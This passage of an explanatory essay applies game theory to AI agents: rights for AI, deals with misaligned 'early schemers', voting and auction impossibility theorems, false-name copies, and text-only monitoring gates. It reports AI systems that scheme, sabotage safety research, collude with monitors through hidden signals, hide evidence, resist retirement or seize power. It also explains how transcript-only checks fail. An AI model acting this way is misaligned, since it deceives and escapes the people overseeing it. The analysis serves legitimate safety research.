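| Humans secure part of the prize in advance | 50, placed permanently beyond the AI's reach |
| Peace brings trade that a fight would end | Worth 20 to each side |

If humans already had 50 secure, for example, the two sides would fight only over the other 50. The AI could then expect 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30 from a later fight, so humans could keep 20 of the contested half, or 70 in total. An AI could also solve the problem by proving that it had altered itself to honour the agreement, but nobody can yet check such a proof for a large model.

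Salib and Goldstein use Fearon's argument to criticize purely protective rights, and they maintain that trade avoids the trap. The example shows that this works only if trade is valuable enough compared with the shift in power. Trade must also continue after the shift, when the AI will be most tempted to fight.

### Whether people will have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein use the principle of comparative advantage to argue that AI systems could still have reason to hire people even if the systems could do everything better and more cheaply. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, and an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the work herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster.

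An AI can copy itself, so its time may not be scarce, but it may run short of computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, the AI gains by hiring people to maintain its machines, because people don't need chips to live and it can save its own for more valuable work. People do need energy, however. If energy is scarce and the AI uses less of it than people do for the same work, it does better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power, which would leave chips as the limit. This is possible, but it makes people's safety depend on which resource runs out first.

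Even with the right kind of shortage, comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade would benefit both sides, not that people could live on what they earned or that the AI would gain more from trading with them than from taking what they own. People could also sell land or materials, but only once.

If the AI can foresee when trade will stop being worthwhile, it has a reason to attack at that point. People who expect this have a reason to attack earlier, and cooperation can unravel back to the start, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful equilibrium requires an indefinite number of trades. The law could help by restricting AI systems' progress at the jobs people still do better, but this would make those jobs less productive.

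### Rights, power and responsibility

An AI that can own property could buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights can't make conflict with a moderately powerful AI more likely, because without rights both sides would attack anyway. In their model, the danger is that peace gives the AI time to become overwhelmingly powerful, leaving people with no chance in a war they might have won earlier.

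The reply depends on the original payoff table being accurate. If an AI would have stayed peaceful without rights, for instance because it depended on people, granting it rights could give it more power without preventing a war.

To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons and political influence, and they might have to disclose how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. The penalty for a violation would depend on how far it helped the AI escape control, since the violation might do no immediate harm. Fines could deter AI systems once they had property to lose. But somebody must be able to collect the fine, and an AI strong enough to threaten humanity might be strong enough to refuse to pay.

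People could also make an attack more harmful to the AI. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. This would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips. In the Fearon example, raising the AI's cost of a later fight from 10 to 50 would be enough, even if the humans' cost stayed at 10.

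Legal rights for AI systems might be hard to withdraw once the systems had become part of everyday life. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would unite to override those rights if an AI did something terrifying. That makes granting rights less dangerous for people, but it also makes the rights less valuable to an AI, which could lose them if people panicked over something another AI did.

Giving AI systems legal personhood could also obscure human responsibility. A company could blame an independent AI for an accident, and the AI might own too little to compensate the victims. Salib and Goldstein welcome laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI, but they expect such laws to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. A legislature could grant AI systems rights and still hold their developers liable. But a developer that has to pay for an AI's misconduct will want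 the power to shut it down, and the rights are meant to restrict that power.

### Paying a misaligned system to come forward

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* makes a less ambitious proposal, which needs no new legal status for AI systems. Developers would bargain with an AI that secretly works against them but has no more than about a 1% chance of taking over. A more capable model will soon replace this AI, and the two probably won't share goals, so the early AI and its developers both stand to lose if the later model seizes power.

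The AI could admit that it is misaligned and demonstrate the misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, or reveal the signals it uses to collude with its monitors. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI might spend some of the money on computing time to work out what it values, or donate some to a cause. The trustees would keep most of it invested until better tools could show whether the AI had honored the deal.

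How much people would have to offer an AI depends on what it could get by refusing. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is indifferent to risk, people would have to offer it more than half of all resources. If its chance were 1%, they would have to offer just over 1%. Security measures that reduce an AI's chance of success therefore also reduce how much people would have to offer it.

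An AI needs a larger offer if it doubts that people will keep their promise. If the AI with a 1% chance of getting everything thinks there is only a 25% chance that people will deliver, it needs an offer of 4%. If the AI with a 50% chance is equally doubtful, even an offer of everything is too little. An AI will accept a smaller offer if additional resources are worth less to it the more it has. For example, if it values a share of the universe at the square root of that share, a certain 25% is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of everything. This explains the interest in training AI systems to avoid risk.

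#### What a deal can cover

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* cautions that a deal may offer little gain even if both sides trust each other. A developer has little reason to pay an AI it already controls well, and if progress is fast, the next version may be too powerful to buy off. The developer also lacks the authority to promise resources that belong to governments or future generations.

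The AI's promises are also hard to rely on. People can immediately check some evidence of misalignment, such as a security flaw the AI admits it planted, but they usually can't check a promise not to seize power until much later. A model may also behave differently in different conversations, so an agreement with one copy may not bind the others. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that every copy knows about it, but this has no effect on a copy that doesn't care about the agreement.

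Paying AIs to confess to scheming can encourage them to scheme. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI could respond by scheming more and keeping the evidence. Limiting the offer to conduct before a certain date would reduce this incentive, unless the AI expected another offer later.

Confessing may also be a bad deal for the AI. Salib told Transformer that an AI that exposes itself invites its developers to modify it or keep it out of use, so it loses whatever it might have achieved. The developer's offer has to make up for that loss. Even negotiating is risky, because showing interest in the offer suggests that the AI has something to hide. One remedy in the *Taxonomy* is to tell every model, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it were misaligned. The developer then learns nothing from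 the negotiation unless the AI accepts.

### Whether an AI would believe the offer

The early AI has Fearon's problem in reverse. Its bargaining position weakens as its successor approaches, and it has to hand over its information before people have fully kept their side of the deal. Redwood Research and *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* both treat the difficulty of making human promises credible as a main obstacle to such deals.

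An AI has unusually good reasons to doubt a human's offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that people control much of the evidence behind an AI's beliefs. Researchers often put models in invented situations without telling them, so an offer of money might be another test. Even if the offer is real, the AI can't own the money, and whoever opened its bank account could empty it.

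The *Taxonomy* is more optimistic about bargaining with AI systems that do AI research. Such a system would know how difficult it is to plant false beliefs in a model, and might conclude that faking an elaborate offer would be harder than honouring it. This works only if some evidence remains too hard to fake, so the *Taxonomy* suggests considering a halt to some research on implanting beliefs. Bargaining also conflicts with safety testing. Developers need tests that a model can't tell from the real task so they can screen out misaligned systems, but they can't bargain with such a system unless it can tell that their offer isn't a test.

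Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that AI companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would attach a trusted label to genuine statements, including offers, and compensate models that it had deceived in safety tests. It would have to use the label sparingly, because if it labelled every real situation, a model could treat anything unlabelled as a test.

Developers can also offer deals that require little trust from the AI. The *Taxonomy* favours deals that the parties can complete quickly, with compensation that the AI can verify and nobody can take back. Computing time that the AI uses immediately is safer for it than shares it might receive in ten years.

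#### Offers and promises so far

Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, to test whether this would stop it from deceiving the experimenters. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time when offered a deal, and the researchers did donate $4,000.

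The money made no more difference than a chance to raise the objection directly with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model may only have wanted somebody to hear its objection. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did not do better work when a preferred outcome was at stake. The trial involved one model, which is now old, and is better evidence that researchers can keep a promise than that paying a model can make it honest.

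Anthropic also made a more general promise in November 2025, to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. It did not promise to act on those preferences. Keeping the weights costs the company little and makes retirement less final, so it may give a model slightly less reason to resist being retired. But a stored model can't pursue its goals, and the promise does not protect a model in use from retraining.

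The people Transformer interviewed all recommended regular experiments in which researchers make models real offers and keep their word. A company with such a record would have something to lose by cheating, because later models could refuse to deal with it. But those models would have to learn about the record, largely from training data that the company had selected.

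## What no set of rules can achieve

Many of the failures in earlier trials had causes that a better designer could correct, such as a fine that was too small or a contract that took too long to sign. Other failures would occur under any rules. Economists have proved several theorems showing that no rule can have all of certain desirable properties at once. A designer can give up one of the properties or find a setting where the theorem's premises are false, so whether a theorem applies to AI agents depends on whether they meet its premises.

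### Votes that reward insincerity

Agents may have to choose their own rules, as they did when Tewolde and colleagues let them vote on contracts and mediators. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits what voting can achieve. It applies to any voting rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the options that can win always wins, or some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives a familiar example, in which a voter whose favourite has no realistic chance claims to prefer the second-best candidate to keep out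 the worst.

Agents don't submit rankings in approval voting, which Tewolde and colleagues used, but Gibbard also proved a version of the theorem for other kinds of ballot. An agent that likes contract X best, Y next and Z least has to decide whether to approve Y. If X and Y are close in votes, approving Y may make X lose. If Y and Z are close, not approving Y may let Z win, so no ballot is best in both cases. Tewolde and colleagues broke ties at random, so the theorem for rules without chance doesn't strictly apply, but the agent faces the same difficulty. This probably mattered little in their trials, because some proposal usually won unanimous approval. It would matter more if the contracts divided the gains differently, and agents that can predict how others will vote, as copies of one model might, are well placed to gain by voting strategically.

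With only two options, majority voting makes honesty a dominant strategy. With more, honesty can still be dominant if the voters' preferences are simple enough, for example when each voter wants the outcome as close as possible to its own ideal point on a scale. Suppose three agents are choosing the size of a penalty, and their ideals are 2, 5 and 9. If the rule takes the average of their claims, the third agent can get exactly 9 by claiming 20. If the rule takes the middle claim, the penalty is 5, and no agent can move it closer to its ideal by lying. A rule can also draw one voter at random and adopt its favourite option. No voter then gains by lying, but the rule may select an option that almost everyone else dislikes. The remaining possibility is to let voters pay for influence.

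### Honest payments that don't balance

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total reported value. The simplest example is an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Reporting values honestly is a dominant strategy under VCG, but the payments create a new problem.

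Suppose three agents must choose between message formats A and B. Format A is worth 5 more than B to the first agent and 2 more to the second, while B is worth 6 more than A to the third. VCG chooses A, by 7 to 6. Without the first agent, B would have won by 6 to 2, so the first agent pays 4. Without the second, B would have won by 6 to 5, so the second pays 1. The group can't simply share out the 5 it collects. If the third agent received part of the money, it could get more by claiming that B was worth 6.9 more to it, since A would still win but total payments would rise to 6.8. If the money leaves the group instead, the agents keep a net value of 2, less than the 6 they would have had by choosing B with no payments.

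Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If participants may value the outcomes in any way, no rule can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy for everyone, always choose the outcome with the highest total value, and have payments that always add up to zero. This applies to AI agents that share a budget and choose among common facilities as much as it does to people. A designer can return some of the money through rebates that don't depend on the recipient's own report, but can't return all of it in every case. If the platform keeps the surplus, no money is left over, but the platform then profits when its users disagree.

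Another workaround is to require only that honesty be each participant's best response when the others are honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with rules that meet this weaker requirement, balance the budget and choose efficiently. However, a participant that already knows its own preferences may expect to lose under these rules and refuse to take part.

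### Trade that both sides can refuse

Myerson and Satterthwaite's own theorem concerns the case in which participants are free to refuse. A seller owns one item, and a buyer may want it. Each privately knows what the item is worth to it, and the two valuations are independent. Each valuation can fall anywhere in a known range, the ranges overlap, and both parties care only about their average gain. Then no trading rule can have all four of these properties:

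- Honest: each party does best by reporting its true valuation if the other does.
- Voluntary: neither party expects to lose by taking part, once it knows its own valuation.
- Self-financing: no outsider adds money.
- Efficient: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Erika values her piano at $500, and Peter values it at $600. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, Peter would pay $500 and Erika would receive $600. Neither could gain by lying, because each person's price depends only on the other's reported valuation. But someone would have to supply the $100 difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

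If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an efficient rule needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which again equals the whole average gain. Without a subsidy, Myerson and Satterthwaite show, the average gap between the two valuations in completed trades must be at least 1/2. Efficient trade would bring that average down to 1/3, because it includes many trades with little to gain. The best rule therefore gives up the least valuable trades and completes a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 1/4 higher. Its average gain is 9/64, and

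(9/64) / (1/6) = 27/32,

or about 84% of what is possible. It loses 7 in 16 of the worthwhile trades, but only the smallest ones. Splitting the difference between two bids already achieves this in its best equilibrium, though bad equilibria can survive here too.

AI agents that trade for different companies often satisfy these premises, since each knows things about its principal that the other doesn't and either can refuse to trade. Ghoroghi applies the theorem to agents that negotiate building improvements on behalf of the owner and tenants, and proposes treating public subsidy as part of the mechanism.

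The premises are also easy to violate. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 that either party may refuse produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough. According to a textbook section, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, related valuations and divisible goods also change the result. Two agents that run on the same model and have seen similar data may well have related estimates of an item's worth, which would let a designer check one report against the other.

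Companies could also commit their agents to a trading rule before they know what any particular item is worth. In the uniform example, each side can expect to gain an average of 1/12 per encounter if trade is efficient and the gains are split equally, so both have reason to agree. If neither can then leave when a particular trade looks bad, efficient trade no longer needs a subsidy.

### Rewards that cost the designer nothing

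A developer that trains two agents together can create reward points at will. It could give Erika's agent 600 points and deduct 500 from Peter's, without taking the other 100 from anyone. A system in training also can't refuse to take part. The Green–Laffont and Myerson–Satterthwaite theorems therefore don't apply to these rewards. The ability to create points also makes peer scoring possible.

Some evidence suggests that a budget limit matters in training. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), an artificial planner learned to reward and punish other learning agents so that they would cooperate. When the planner could only redistribute rewards among the agents, it did worse in the stag hunt but not in Chicken.

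The escape works mostly when one developer controls both agents and cares about their combined result, such as when a company's own agents compete for its computer chips. If the agents work for Erika and Peter, reward points are worth nothing to either of them. Erika wants a high price, so she will prefer an agent that overstates her valuation, whatever score an honest agent got in training. Once the payments have to satisfy the agents' principals, the designer needs real money again, and both theorems apply again.

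### One bidder under several names

The results so far assume that the designer can count the participants, but in an online auction, one bidder can pose as several. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) found in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that false names can defeat VCG when people bid on combinations of items.

Suppose a rival offers 100 for a pair of items and nothing for either one alone, and another bidder values the pair at 80. If that bidder bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 80. Instead, the bidder enters under two names, each offering 100 for a different item. VCG gives one item to each name because that allocation has the highest total reported value, 200. Each name pays the value the others lose because of its presence. Without the first name, the others could have had 100, either from the rival or from the second name, and they still get 100 with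 it present. The first name therefore pays 0, and so does the second. The bidder wins both items for nothing, the seller loses the 80 it would have received, and the items go to someone who values them less than the rival does.

A cleverer payment formula would not solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no such auction can always give the items to those who value them most if honest bidding under a single name is to be a dominant strategy and taking part is voluntary. Their proof works as follows with particular numbers:

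1. One bidder values the first item at 10, another values the second item at 10, and a rival values only the pair, at 11. Efficiency gives each single-item bidder its item. Either would still win if its valuation were just over 1, so its price can't be more than about 1. Otherwise it would either lose by being honest or gain by bidding lower.
2. Somebody who values each item at 10 could pose as both of these bidders and pay about 2 in total. To remove the temptation, the auction must charge such a bidder no more than about 2 when it uses one name.
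3. Somebody who values each item at only 5 should lose to the rival, by 10 to 11. But by claiming to value each item at 10, it can win both for about 2. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy.

A person may need only another email address to create a second identity, but the operator of an AI agent can start thousands of copies, give each one its own account and history, and have them all follow one plan. Besides manipulating auctions, the copies could outvote other agents when a group chooses a contract, praise each other in a reputation system, or confirm each other's reports in peer scoring. Designers usually worry about separate agents secretly colluding, but an owner can coordinate copies of one agent without arranging a side deal.

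VCG remains safe in some auctions, such as a sale of identical units in which each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. An auction of computing hours might qualify if every job can use any number of hours, but it would not if a job needs eight chips at once and can do nothing with seven.

Elsewhere the designer must give up some efficiency or learn more about identities. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that resists false names but doesn't guarantee the best allocation. In simulations it still did better than always selling everything as one bundle. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes checking only whether certain groups of bids came from different agents, and discarding some of the bids if they didn't. In the example, checking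 the two winning names would expose the trick.

A fee for each name is cruder. The false bidder gains 80 by using two names, so the fee would have to exceed 40, which would also drive away honest bidders who stand to gain less than the fee. A refundable deposit helps only if somebody detects the false names, because otherwise the bidder gets it back. Conitzer and Yokoo conclude that the most promising approaches combine mechanism design with other techniques. For AI agents, the obvious addition is a registry that links every agent to a legal owner, as in the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

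### Situations that a contract can't tell apart

Auctions and votes have well-defined outcomes, but most work doesn't. A contract for such work is incomplete because it doesn't distinguish every situation that matters. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared such a contract to the reward function that a developer writes for an AI system. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase because breaking it doesn't affect the reward. A human worker would walk round the vase, because law and custom supply many of the terms that an employment contract leaves out. Adding a penalty for broken vases corrects only that omission. On this view, developers should expect every reward function to have gaps, and need systems that can fill them as a conscientious employee would.

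Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to dealings among AI agents. They sort all possible situations into groups that the rules can't tell apart. The rules must treat every situation in a group alike, even when different actions would be best in each. Their theorem assumes that under any mechanism the designer could use, there is a positive chance of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. It follows that selfish agents fall short of the best possible average welfare, even in their best equilibrium. The shortfall is at least

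*π* × *L*,

where *π* is the probability of the least likely situation and *L* is the smallest amount of total welfare that any outcome short of the best one loses.

The proof is short. Where no best outcome is an equilibrium, the agents end up with something worse, and in other situations they can't do better than the best, so the average must fall short. This makes the conclusion nearly a restatement of the assumption. The substance is in two further results about when the assumption holds in a social dilemma:

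- Some defection leaves no evidence. If the enforcer's records look the same whether or not an agent defects, every payment based on those records is the same too, so the defector keeps its whole gain.
- Penalties have a limit. If defecting gains an agent 1 and the designer can make it at most 0.8 worse off, defecting still pays.

Real AI agents often meet one of these conditions, since much of their work is hard to inspect and few of them own much. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can verify everything relevant and impose penalties of any size. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge an older objection from Maskin and Tirole, who argued that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate can write a contract in terms of those payoffs, without describing the events behind them. Later economists disputed whether such commitments are realistic. The first version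 of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss. Its abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML says that no "common" mechanism can, which is closer to what the theorem supports.

#### How large the loss is

The theorem proves that some welfare is lost but not that the amount is large. In the experiments, two agents each chose to cooperate or defect and to make a high or low effort. A contract could depend on whether they cooperated or defected but not on their effort. The table shows a game that fits the researchers' formula, after a contract has ruled out defection.

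| | Second agent: high effort | Second agent: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: high effort | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| First agent: low effort | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

Two agents who both work hard get 32 in total, but each could gain 2 by slacking, and the contract can't prevent that. In the best equilibrium under the contract, one agent works and the other slacks, for a total of 31. Without a contract, both agents would defect and get 8 in total. The contract recovers 23 of the 24 points that selfish play would lose, and the remaining loss of 1 is unavoidable.

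Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 such games, with and without hidden effort, on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave a third set neither instruction. The table shows how often the prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort ended in the best total outcome.

| | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
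|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Agreement without enforcement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Contract enforced by code | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, prosocial agents reached the best outcome about 60 percentage points more often than selfish ones. When effort was not hidden, the difference fell to 16 points and was not statistically significant. This fits the theory, but the measure exaggerates the loss because it counts an outcome worth 31 out of 32 as a failure. Selfish agents with an enforced contract earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without one. Most of that loss was probably avoidable, since some selfish agents still defected openly.

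The most surprising result is in the middle column, where agents with neither instruction reached the best outcome in 89% of games after making an agreement that nobody enforced. Huang and colleagues estimate from the models' behaviour without contracts that four of the five give almost no weight to others' welfare. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 89%, unless models keep their promises for some reason other than concern for others.

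In a second experiment, agents fished from a shared pond whose stock regrew each month. Groups with the most prosocial agents caught about 120 more units in total than wholly selfish groups, and kept the pond alive about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 units to the catch. Enforced contracts added nothing, and when the pond regrew at a fixed rate they lowered the catch by about 28 units. The agents could have written an ideal contract in that case, but they set limits far below what the pond could sustain and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient. The contracts failed because they were badly drafted, not because rules couldn't have worked. Selfish agents also tried to exceed the enforced limit in 28% of rounds, so the limit affected their catch more than their motives.

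#### Agents that care about others

Huang and colleagues model a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus *λ* times the group's total. In the table of efforts, an agent that slacks while its partner works hard gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, so it works hard only if *λ* is at least 2. Open defection would gain it 5 and lower the total by 12, so a *λ* of about 0.42 is enough to prevent it. Concern for others is thus least effective against hidden lapses that do little harm, which contracts also miss.

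The researchers prove that if *λ* is high enough, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium, provided that the agents can tell which outcome is best. If the best outcome is already an equilibrium among selfish agents, it remains one when *λ* is raised for everyone. The near-perfect scores in the experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that follows an instruction to maximise the group's total will do so when one outcome is clearly best.

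All this requires the other agents to be prosocial too, because a single selfish agent can exploit the rest. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might check each other's code before they cooperate. Finding a prosocial instruction in a prompt is easy, but nobody can yet read an agent's dispositions from its weights. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that providers and users must also choose to make their agents prosocial. That choice is itself a social dilemma, since each company would prefer that only its rivals' agents be generous.

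It also matters whose welfare the agents value. Two sellers that maximise their joint profit are prosocial towards each other, but they form a cartel. The designer would have to make them value their customers' welfare as well.

The proposal gives up one of the main attractions of the game-theoretic approach, which was that it could govern AI systems whatever their aims. If hidden lapses matter, somebody has to give the agents good aims, which is the alignment problem again. The theory is still useful because it shows how much concern for others a given set of rules requires. Suppose random inspections impose an average penalty of 1 for low effort. Slacking then gains an agent only 1, and the *λ* it needs falls from 2 to 1, so better rules reduce how much agents need to care about others. Good aims also depend on good rules. In a workshop paper, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, including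 Huang, argue that aligned individuals are not enough without design at the level of the group.

### Checks that read only the transcript

A rule can't respond to a difference that its enforcer can't see. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for teams of language models. In these teams, one model divides up a task, others do the parts, and all of them write lessons into a shared memory that guides their later work. A gate decides which lessons to keep. The theorem applies to gates that read only the text the models produce, such as an AI judge that never sees a test result.

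The proof uses two environments in which the models would write exactly the same text, but a lesson that helps in one does harm in the other. Suppose the team's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.2 in both. A helpful lesson halves the error to 0.1, while a harmful one halves the distance to 1, raising the error to 0.6. A gate that receives only text must treat the lesson the same way in both environments. If it accepts, the average error across the two rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If it rejects every such lesson, the error stays at 0.2. Whatever the gate does, and for however long, the error in at least one environment will be no lower than at the start.

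A gate with access to the actual error accepts only the helpful lessons. If a quarter of all proposed lessons are helpful, the average error falls by an eighth each round, to about 0.05 after ten rounds.

The result holds for a judge of any intelligence. *Global Coherence* (2026), which proves related theorems about teams of agents, describes them as concerning "missing information, not bounded intelligence". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They asked agents to cancel a customer's reservation when two reservations matched the name. If the search listed both, 36 older models went ahead without asking in 20% of runs, and the newest Claude and GPT models never did. If the search returned only the first match, the older models went ahead 79% of the time and the newest ones at least 93% of the time, about as often as when only one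 reservation existed. The newer models were much more careful than the older ones, but only when the search results showed the ambiguity.

The transcript theorem correctly rules out a text-only gate that is sure to improve matters in every environment, but it does not rule out one that usually helps. In their own trials with a cooking game, Chen and colleagues measured how often gates accepted helpful and harmful lessons.

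| Gate | Helpful lessons accepted | Harmful lessons accepted | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons at all | – | – | 0.65 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Text only | 73% | 35% | 0.28 |
| Sees the game's state | 85% | 6% | 0.14 |

The text-only gate clearly helped in this game, because the text usually contained clues about which lessons were good. It failed when the facts changed but the text stayed the same. In another game, the researchers changed the best option halfway through. The gate that had access to results detected the change within about one round, while the text-only gate had not detected it after 20. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tests when to intervene in a team's work, also found an advantage in using past results. Prompting a language model to decide when to intervene raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points, and a rule calibrated on past results raised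 it by 12.3, while intervening every time lowered it by 6.6.

A transcript can also be sufficient by itself. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete mathematical proof contains everything a checker needs. For other tasks, the usual remedy is to let the gate run tests or inspect the outcome. The tests must then measure the right thing, but a test suite is also an incomplete contract and can omit part of what matters. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers that may overrule an agent only with suitable evidence, warns that if the required evidence has such an omission, the gate will very reliably protect the wrong objective.

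Incentives offer another way around the theorem, which assumes that the models would write the same text in both environments. If some agents have seen the facts and do best by reporting them, their reports will differ between the environments, and a judge can tell from the reports alone which environment it is in. Debate and peer scoring are both meant to produce such reports. They can succeed only if at least one agent has access to the facts and the agents don't agree on what to write.
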